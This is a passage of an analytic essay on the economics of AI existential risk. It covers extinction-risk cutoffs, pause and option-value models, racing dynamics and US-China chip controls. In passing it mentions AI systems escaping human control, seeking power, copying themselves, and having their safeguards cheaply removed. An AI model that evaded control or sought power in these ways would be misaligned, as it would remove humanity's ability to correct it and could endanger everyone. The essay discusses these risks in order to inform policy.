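Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the average American rate, and that δ is 1%. Then g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on u. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and the value of a year of life rises by as much as the natural logarithm of consumption does. A rise of 4 therefore requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10%. The cumulative risk of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%, which the planner accepts in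 exchange for a 67% chance of making everyone 55 times richer.

If the annual extinction risk, δ, is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. Doubling δ changes the answer from running the AI for 40 years to never running it. Jones calls both values "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. Anyone who quotes the one-in-three figure as what economics recommends is leaving out how much it depends on δ.

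### Why great wealth buys so little safety

The result is just as sensitive to risk aversion, which Jones represents with the parameter γ. It sets how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the utility of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), and to a quarter if γ is 2. These are the results when g is 10% and δ is 1%:

| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption rises to | Total extinction risk |
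|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ above 1, utility has an upper bound. For γ = 2, Jones's figures make the utility of a year equal to 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year is now worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. Higher consumption can therefore increase the value of a year of life by at most a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of it. In the logarithmic case, utility has no upper bound, and a 55-fold increase in consumption raises it from 6 to 10.

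In his October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones makes the same point less formally. He says people don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would get more from extra years to enjoy what they have.

Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because at 1 or below the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach a singularity, by which he means infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, and it is hard to disagree. But the ceiling that values above 1 put on utility may not be fixed. Trammell, another economist, has pointed out that a very rich person today can buy medicines and devices that no king could have bought a thousand years ago. If AI keeps inventing things that money can't buy now, the ceiling may rise, in which case a calculation that holds it fixed will underestimate the gains.

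Risk aversion also affects who would want to take the gamble. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by his Stanford institute, SIEPR, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate much more risk than the average person. If so, their willingness to go ahead is poor evidence that everyone else should accept the risk. Poverty also makes the gamble more attractive. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would gain from running the AI even when δ is 2%. That is a serious point against wealthy critics of AI, but only if the growth reaches poor countries, as Jones assumes when he gives everyone the same percentage increase.

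### Longer lives

In Jones's fuller model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, so δ is now a one-time probability rather than an annual one. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays at 1% or halves, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

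The risk cutoff is the δ at which the planner is indifferent:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Because utility has a ceiling when γ is 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption changes the cutoff very little. Halving the death rate raises it much more, from 4.9% to 29.0% for γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

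Jones's explanation is that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Extra money adds less and less utility as people get richer, but a year of life gained is worth as much as a year of life lost. The model discounts the future by 1% a year for time, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for deaths. An endless stream of years discounted at 2% is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5% and the stream is worth about 67 years. Three-quarters of 67 is about 50, so the planner could accept a 25% chance of extinction for the longer lives alone.

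This supports Andreessen's claim about lost lives much better than anything in his manifesto does. It also shows that longer life matters more than wealth in justifying the risk. On Jones's more cautious settings, someone who thinks AI will make people rich but won't help them live much longer should refuse a risk of even 5%. But the mortality figure is as speculative as the risk, since no technology has ever suddenly halved the death rate in a rich country.

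Jones expected that caring more about the future would make the planner more careful, and it does when AI brings wealth but not longer life. When he lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost fully, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3. Without discounting, this cutoff falls to zero, because a finite gain can't make up for risking an endless future.

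If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff instead rises above 90%. The discount rate in this case is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the stream of future years is worth about 182 years without AI and 2,000 with it. This elevenfold gain depends on choosing a discount rate so close to zero that half a percentage point makes an enormous difference. It also depends on a fixed birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. Even without faster population growth, the acceptable risk can be large. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, and a planner who doesn't discount the future accepts a risk of up to 50%. Concern for future people therefore doesn't always favour caution, but the 90% figure depends heavily on how Jones sets up the problem.

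A more important assumption is that a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. For any one person, both mean a one-in-ten chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and that counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh says extinction differs from an ordinary disaster because nobody is left to rebuild.

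Jones's model assumes that births are proportional to the number of people alive, so a society that lost a tenth of its people would stay a tenth smaller forever. The model therefore misses an important difference between extinction and smaller losses, which is that real populations recover from the latter. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, but Europe later had far more people than before. Anyone who takes an impersonal view therefore has reason to think the model's cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk are too high. This objection has much less force on a person-affecting view, which makes it easier to defend accepting some chance of death from AI to prevent cancer deaths now.

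### Adding the option to wait

All these cutoffs come from a choice between developing AI now and never developing it, but few people who want safety measures propose giving up AI forever. Jones names this as a limitation. He says that spending on safety may lower the risk, that it may be best to delay until the risk has stopped falling, and that calculations like his would apply only then.

In Jones's figures, the cutoff is 29.0% with γ = 2, 10% growth and deaths cut by half. If the risk is 10%, going ahead at once is far better than never going ahead. But waiting a year would be just as good as going ahead at once if it lowered the risk to about 9.5%, and better if it lowered the risk further. This is because deaths and extinction are measured in the same units. During a year's delay, about an extra 0.5% of people die who would have lived, so the delay has to reduce the chance of extinction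 by about half a percentage point to make up for it. Safety research might achieve less than that in a year, or much more. Nobody knows, and the 29% cutoff can't be used to estimate it.

Tom Houlden, whom Jones thanks in both his papers, worked through a version of this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists. He first changed the simpler model so that the economy grows by 2% a year even when the AI is off. Jones had left that growth out, so his planner had to choose between AI and no progress. With 10% growth from AI, an annual risk of 1% and nearly logarithmic utility, Houlden found that the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, it falls to zero, and the 4% and 2% risks that Jones's more cautious planners accepted are no longer worth taking. The change matters much less if AI brings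 30% growth, because 2% is small by comparison.

Houlden next added a six-month pause, using 30% growth. He assumed the pause would cut the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause left people slightly worse off because it delayed growth. It helped only when the benefit of extra wealth fell slowly as people got richer, and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. But the best case raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses were around 0.4%. Houlden said he would be very cautious about taking such figures seriously.

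He then let the planner choose how long to pause, with the annual risk falling by a fixed percentage each year of the pause. At 10% a year, a five-year pause cuts an annual risk of 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. His original results suggested that no pause was worthwhile unless safety improved quickly and either extra wealth kept much of its value or the discount rate was low. That would have been useful to opponents of a pause, since most economists think extra wealth loses its value fairly fast.

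The finding was partly a mistake. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that his code had found local rather than global optima, meaning answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. In some cases where the old table had no pause, the new code finds that a pause is optimal. Houlden left the old table in the post, so readers who skip the note at the top will draw the wrong conclusion. The correction doesn't mention the six-month results, but they deserve some caution too.

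Even the corrected model assumes that waiting makes AI safer by itself, though Houlden says that a pause would need investment in safety research to have any effect. He also leaves out what people might learn about the size of the danger while they wait, which is central to Acemoglu and Lensman's work on technologies whose harms are hard to reverse. His model doesn't count the deaths a pause could cause by delaying cures, which Bostrom put at the centre of his timing models in 2026.

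### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones had previously asked whether to develop AI. In his next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumed that companies would develop it and asked what share of national income was worth spending to make it safer. Here C is the consumption people give up to fund that spending, and the spending doesn't delay cures.

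Jones begins with Covid-19, a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. In response, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least 0.3%. Jones admits the comparison has many limitations, including that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

Jones's second argument is stronger. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If spending could remove the whole risk, it would be worth spending 5% to 10% of income a year over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives.

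It probably couldn't, so the rest of the paper is about how well the spending works. Jones's rule is that

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With what he regards as low values for all three, 0.01, 1% and 180 years of consumption, the answer is 1.8%. For a fuller calculation he makes the following assumptions, and then varies them in 10 million simulations:

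| Assumption | Main estimate | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without the spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

He also sets γ at 2, discounts the future by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending that much for a third of a percentage point makes sense only because the lives at stake are worth so much. If the original risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. If Jones counts future people equal in number to the present population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

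In Jones's simulations, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%, where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Starting from the main estimates, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making spending a fifth as effective would bring the best share to zero. So a critic who thinks safety research is mostly useless can accept everything Jones says about the value of life and still oppose the spending.

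That critic would be challenging the weakest part of the paper. Surveys at least record what researchers think the risk is, and in the one Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, well above his 1%. There is no comparable evidence on how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. This assumption also makes a big difference to the results. The rough calculation that gave 1.8% uses an effectiveness of 0.01, whereas the assumptions behind 15.8% imply about 0.275.

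Jones's practical recommendation is far smaller than his main estimate. In his October 2025 slides, he says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of American GDP. He thinks AI companies will spend too little on their own because they don't bear the risk they impose on everyone else, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that the planner in its model would give up more to remove the danger when AI makes the economy grow faster, because there is more to lose.

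Slides for an August 2025 talk on the same spending question also list the option of concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research. Jones doesn't calculate how this would change his earlier cutoffs, but the effect would be large, because his planners accept most of the risk in exchange for longer life. If narrow medical systems could halve the death rate without endangering everyone, a more powerful and more dangerous AI would add only wealth. For γ = 2, the highest risk worth taking for that AI would fall from 29.0% to about 4%.

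## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Jones's planner either develops AI now or never does. People can also wait, and how much waiting is worth depends largely on whether they can undo a mistake. Suppose two AI systems each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, one that does 30 units of damage at once and another that does 3 units a year for ten years. If nobody reacts, the expected loss is 1.5 units either way. But people would surely withdraw the slower system once they saw the damage, and if that took a year, its expected loss would be only 0.15 units. To avoid the sudden disaster, they have to learn of the danger before they deploy the system.

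Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about developing land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applied it to a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who simply compare the road's average benefit with the forest's average value ignore the fact that they can postpone cutting down an old forest but can't undo it. They therefore make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk at all. Arrow and Fisher thought irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, but that those benefits may still exceed its costs.

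### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a system yields 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 5% chance that it is disastrous, in which case it yields no benefit and does 30 units of harm.

| Choice | If safe (95%) | If disastrous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −30 | 8.0 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 9 | −30 | 7.05 |
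| Deploy now, with a disaster that people can stop | 10 | −3 | 9.35 |

Learning the truth is worth 1.5 units, the difference between 8.55 and 7.05. Waiting means losing a year of benefits, worth 0.95, so people gain 0.55 from being able to wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that a company deciding when to build a factory faces the same calculation, and that there is no gain from waiting if nobody learns anything by it.

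The chance to learn more by waiting greatly lowers the risk worth accepting. If the choice were now or never, deploying would be worthwhile up to a 25% chance of disaster. But when a year's wait would reveal whether deployment would cause a disaster, deploying immediately is best only if the chance is below about 3.2%.

Real tests are less reliable than this one. A test that never raised a false alarm would still have to catch at least 63% of disastrous systems to be worth a year's delay. And if the chance of disaster is 3% instead of 5%, deploying now is slightly better than waiting, even for a perfect test. Estimates like these also seem to matter for real forests. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than basic questions such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

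### Why Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which they first circulated in 2023. They ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses.

In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It harms every sector of the economy that uses the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Half of those sectors can then go back to the old technology, and half are stuck with the new one. The planner is risk-neutral, so any caution comes from irreversibility, not risk aversion.

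People in the model learn just by living through time without a disaster, however little of the new technology they use. After 20 quiet years, the 20% chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance of being stuck. At the start, μ × λ × η is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. On the paper's assumptions, a sector in the middle of the range of possible damage, with a technology that improves by 2.6% a year, would lose the equivalent of 193 years of today's output if it were stuck. Half a percent of that is almost a year's output. The sector waits because the new technology starts out no better than the old one and so doesn't make up for this expected loss.

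The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow more and more quickly as the fear of disaster fades. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because its damage also grows faster and a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate of 4%. Growth of 3.8% almost cancels that rate, so damage that continues for centuries counts nearly in full, and the loss from being stuck rises from 193 years of output to 1,050. With a discount rate of 5%, it would rise only from 117 years to 200. The result reverses for sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the output, which should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

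Companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the sectors where it could do most harm until a disaster looks unlikely. They don't recommend a 40-year halt to AI research. Their model is also a poor guide to extinction, because keeping AI out of schools can protect schools, but a system that escaped human control might endanger people who had never adopted it. The 20% is a rough figure, which they got by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of experts to allow for less severe misuse.

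### Harms that only use reveals

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption that people learn about AI's harms without using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this "lab learning" and argues that it misses harms that depend on how people behave. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. AI that makes students' work harder to assess might demotivate them, but over a longer period it might also give them personal tuition.

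His model has two periods. Suppose each is a year, that AI brings a benefit of 1 each year, and that a harmful AI also does 3 units of damage each year. If people can't learn whether the AI is harmful, adopting it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If a year's use reveals whether it is harmful and people can then withdraw it, adopting it is worthwhile as long as that chance is below one in two. Someone who puts the chance at 40% should therefore adopt the AI, partly to learn whether it is harmful.

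In general, the limit is (1 + w)b ÷ (d + wb), where b is the benefit, d is the damage and w is the weight on the second year. The January 2024 version of the paper mistakenly prints a minus sign instead of the plus in the denominator. With equal weight on both years, the misprinted formula would imply that the AI in this example should be adopted even if it were certain to be harmful.

For the person at 40%, adopting is worth 0.4 units. A laboratory test that revealed the truth in a year would be worth 0.6, despite the lost benefits. So Gans's argument for speed works only to the extent that such tests don't exist. It also weakens if people can't withdraw the AI, as he recognises. He compares adoption in the first period with what a planner would choose if learning were impossible:

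| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or the same for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more. Gans is mostly thinking of familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he associates catastrophe with future AI rather than the systems of the time.

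Economists had the same disagreement over land in the 1980s. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agreed that the case for some development is stronger if only development produces the information. Oil companies, for example, have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off California, but nobody needs to clear a forest to study its medicinal plants. Fisher and Hanemann therefore asked whether the information requires development and, if so, how much, since a few wells may provide as much information as a whole oil field.

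AI companies can often learn from limited trials, just as drillers can learn from a few wells. In the worked example, suppose that a company deploys its system to a tenth of users for a year and learns the truth about the risk. If a disaster would also be a tenth of the size, the trial is worth about 8.5 units, nearly as much as a perfect laboratory test. If even a small trial could cause the full disaster, it is worth only about 7.1, and deploying to everyone would be better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, also favours limited trials, but cautions that thinking in terms of options requires a "bounded downside", meaning a limit on the possible losses. Losses are usually limited when a chatbot gives customers bad advice, but may not be when a system could copy itself or help someone make a pathogen.

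People keep what they learned from a system after it is withdrawn. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. If a released model helped someone discover such a recipe, switching the model off would be too late. Nielsen adds that some recipes are dangerous only if defences aren't ready, which is another reason to wait. In the example, waiting a year would be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything about the system, provided people used the time to cut the chance of disaster from 5% to below 2.6%.

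The benefit of a pause may also depend on when it happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause for a fixed period of safety research. Early research protects more of the later development, but some findings may be obsolete by the time stronger models arrive. Researchers who wait may get more done with those models, but by then everyone has run the earlier risks without protection, and the latest model may be dangerous even during the pause. Doing the research first is best if it is equally productive at any time and never goes out of date. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little amounts to denying both conditions.

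### Betting everything

Cass Sunstein thought that the strong precautionary principle forbids every choice, but he wanted extra precaution against some harms. In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argued that regulators should be willing to pay a premium to avoid irreversible harm while they learn more. In the article's worked example, they should pay at most 0.55 units for the chance to wait and learn. For catastrophes, he wanted regulators to give unlikely worst cases their full weight and sometimes to buy an extra margin of safety, like insurance. If nobody can assign probabilities, he thought it could be reasonable to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. He still wanted regulators to consider what precaution costs and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own.

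Scott Alexander uses a gambling analogy to reach a similar position in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He is responding to Aaronson's warning that campaigners against nuclear power did great harm while feeling sure they were saving the world. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and thinks society should take almost any chance to bet on technology, but he doesn't think it should bet everything.

His gambler has $1,000, can bet any amount once a day at double or nothing, and wins 75% of the time. Betting everything every day raises the gambler's average wealth to about $7,600 after five days, but this average comes entirely from the 24% of cases in which all five bets win. In the other 76%, the gambler has nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow over many bets, the gambler would bet half their money each time.

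Alexander compares leaded petrol and thalidomide to betting only part of one's money, because society mostly recovered from them. Trying a technology that could destroy the world is like betting all of it. If humanity tried ten such technologies, each with an even chance of going well, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving.

The Kelly criterion suits a gambler who values each doubling of wealth equally, but a rational gambler who values every dollar equally should bet everything. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the rule, because the chances of surviving repeated gambles multiply regardless of what people value. He uses even odds only as an illustration. If each gamble instead carried Aaronson's 2% risk, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten of them.

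The argument has little force against a single gamble, which may be worth taking if the odds are good enough, but it matters much more if each new generation of AI models is a new gamble. Jones's 4.9% cutoff applied to a risk that people take once. If they accepted that risk for each of ten generations, the total chance of extinction would be almost 40%. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because the success of safety methods on one generation is some evidence that they will work on the next. Developers can also avoid the problem by taking smaller steps, as long as people could survive the worst result of each step.

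Alexander doesn't want a permanent ban either. He agrees with Aaronson that it would be "pretty depressing" if nobody ever tried to build AI and something else eventually killed everyone.

### Precaution that nobody can undo

Opponents of safety measures can also appeal to option value, because precaution may be irreversible too. The OECD makes this point about climate policy. A government can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions if warming proves mild, nor can it easily undo the warming if it waits. For AI, the equivalent losses from precaution are research teams that break up, companies that close and investment that goes elsewhere.

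A postponed project may also never resume. *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) models an organisation that can carry out only so many projects at once. By the time it learns that a postponed project was safe, newer ones may have taken its place, so the organisation should decide somewhat earlier than option value alone suggests. This is probably a bigger problem for a small medical project that depends on one team than for frontier AI, which investors would be eager to resume.

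Laws can last longer than the reasons for them. American drug companies still have to prove that their products work, as they have since 1962, despite Peltzman's evidence about what the requirement cost. An expiry date forces legislators to decide again, but it doesn't guarantee that they will let a law lapse. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure and still has it.

The most serious version of this objection is that a body controlling the world's most advanced chips, and watching everyone who might use them, could be very hard to remove if it became corrupt or tyrannical. A permanent global dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, so Thierer and Verdon are right to treat centralised control as a danger of the same kind as losing control to AI. The risk of such a dictatorship depends on the policy. A rule requiring companies to report accidents could hardly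 lead to one, but a worldwide licensing agency with its own inspectors might, so its founders would need to give courts and member states real power over it.

Deaths during a delay are also irreversible. If AI would have cured the people who died, speeding up later won't help them. Option value doesn't make their deaths count for less. In the worked example, the unit of benefit lost by waiting a year could consist entirely of lives, and the calculation counts them in full. If critics add an extra penalty for the irreversibility of these deaths, then to be fair they have to add it to deaths in a disaster too.

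People who survive a disaster can learn from it. After the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, researchers identified the virus and developed vaccines, which have protected people ever since. Society could likewise end a pause in AI development that turned out to be a mistake, though too late for those who had died during it. Extinction would make any such recovery impossible, and so could a permanent loss of control to AI, even if it killed no one.

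All of this assumes that whoever waits can still choose later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build human-level AI, where a disaster would ruin both. A planner acting for both would deploy the AI only once the gain exceeded their combined harm. But if one rival waits and the other deploys, the one that waited loses the race and still faces the disaster.

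## The race with China as a reason not to slow down

Most American opponents of a slowdown point to China. Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest danger, and Vice President JD Vance warned about both regulation and authoritarian rivals in a February 2025 speech in Paris. The argument rests on three claims: that the technology would arrive anyway if the United States paused, that China would gain military or political power from the delay, and that AI built first in China would be less safe or leave people less free.

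In the comparison of Δp × L with C, losing power to a rival adds to C, while the rival's progress or carelessness reduces Δp. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone might think that if America paused, China would overtake it but would build AI about as carefully as American companies do.

### Amodei's case against stopping

Amodei thinks the dangers of AI are high but, because of China, still rejects stopping its development. In his January 2026 essay, he called stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that the technology has enormous economic and military value, and that nobody could enforce a halt on authoritarian governments.

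He fears what those governments would do with it. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Armed drones under AI control and systems that read everyone's messages would remove that limit on their power. Abroad, a country with much better AI might find an enemy's nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, so he doubts nuclear weapons would protect the countries that fell behind. And because each generation of AI can help build the next, he thinks a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up.

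The last step matters most because a country that falls a few months behind can recover if leads are temporary, whereas it might never catch up if they grow by themselves. But AI that builds better AI is also one of the two developments that had persuaded Amodei by September that companies must slow down, because it could outrun people's ability to control it. Speeding up that process increases both the harm from losing the race and the danger of winning it.

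In January Amodei proposed to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then "spend" the extra lead on building AI more carefully. His September plan added coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. In November he wanted talks with China and continued export controls, but still no pause.

*Full speed ahead!*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, objects that Amodei is developing AI without the consent of the people he puts at risk. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. His objection about legitimacy is fair, but it doesn't answer the argument about rivals, since a Chinese developer that went first wouldn't seek that consent either. His more damaging objection is that Amodei cites his own experience of building AI systems to play down the theory that they will tend to seek power, but doesn't explain what that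 experience shows. If Amodei underestimates this danger, he also overestimates the benefit of America going first, because an AI that nobody controls would be just as dangerous if an American company built it.

### How a race trades safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which precautions slow teams down. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

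A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

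s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With two teams, µ at 1 and e at 1, s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With µ still at 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
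| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in these cases. So does teams' knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised the three researchers. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't be careful without risking its lead. The risk falls if µ is larger, because capability then matters more to who wins and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

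In the two-team race, each team has a reason to hurry and a reason to seek an agreement. In the top-row case, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team takes full precautions while the other keeps its precautions at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. But if both take full precautions, each still wins half the time and the risk is zero.

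Even without an agreement, one team's restraint can reduce the risk of disaster if the other team sees and believes it. A team whose rival has committed to full precautions gains less from skipping its own, so its best level of precaution rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and the risk of disaster is then 12%. The careful team wins a third of the races, all safely. Without the commitment, it would win half the races, but half of those wins would be disasters.

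These results assume that both teams recognise the danger. A team that thinks AI is harmless won't become more careful because its rival does. In the model, a team with no competitor also has nothing to gain from haste, so the claim that China would build carelessly after an American halt has to rest on evidence about China itself rather than on the model.

### The American lead and the chip controls

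The gap between the best American and Chinese models seems to be a matter of months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that officials could no longer assume a safe six-month lead over China in areas such as cybersecurity. Their report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, describes a model by Zhipu, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions. In September an American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

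Five months is not much less than six, and one skill is a poor measure of overall ability. The more important change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model. The chairs say removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

The American lead in chips looks larger. Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. Anthropic also calls the democracies' lead in computing power substantial and partly credits export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* opposed sales of the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, because it had better memory bandwidth than Chinese chips.

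Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these controls. The evidence is also hard to interpret. If Chinese models stay close despite a shortage of chips, that might mean the controls do little, or that China would have caught up already without them. Telling which is true would require knowing what Chinese developers would have built with more chips.

The House chairs attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying. They say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, because its developers would have less to copy. Copying also explains how China could keep up much better than it explains how China could take the lead. Critics of a pause therefore weaken their case if they say both that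 China depends on American progress and that it would race ahead without it. A pause would still give Chinese developers time to match existing models and improve their own methods.

The race model can represent Amodei's plan to use an extra lead for safety. When each team knows the other's capability, the most precaution the leader can take without being overtaken is its lead divided by the second team's enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.8. Suppose that export controls on chips raise the lead to 0.6 but also double the second team's enmity to 1. The maximum then falls to 0.6. The controls allow more precaution only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. The numbers here are invented, so they don't show whether real controls would do that.

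The real lead is also shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Companies that work at half speed for a year lose six months to a rival that doesn't slow down, which is more than the five-month lead in the Zhipu example. Amodei therefore needs a longer lead or slower Chinese progress. He doubts that chip controls can provide more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

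### Whether Chinese AI would be less free or less safe

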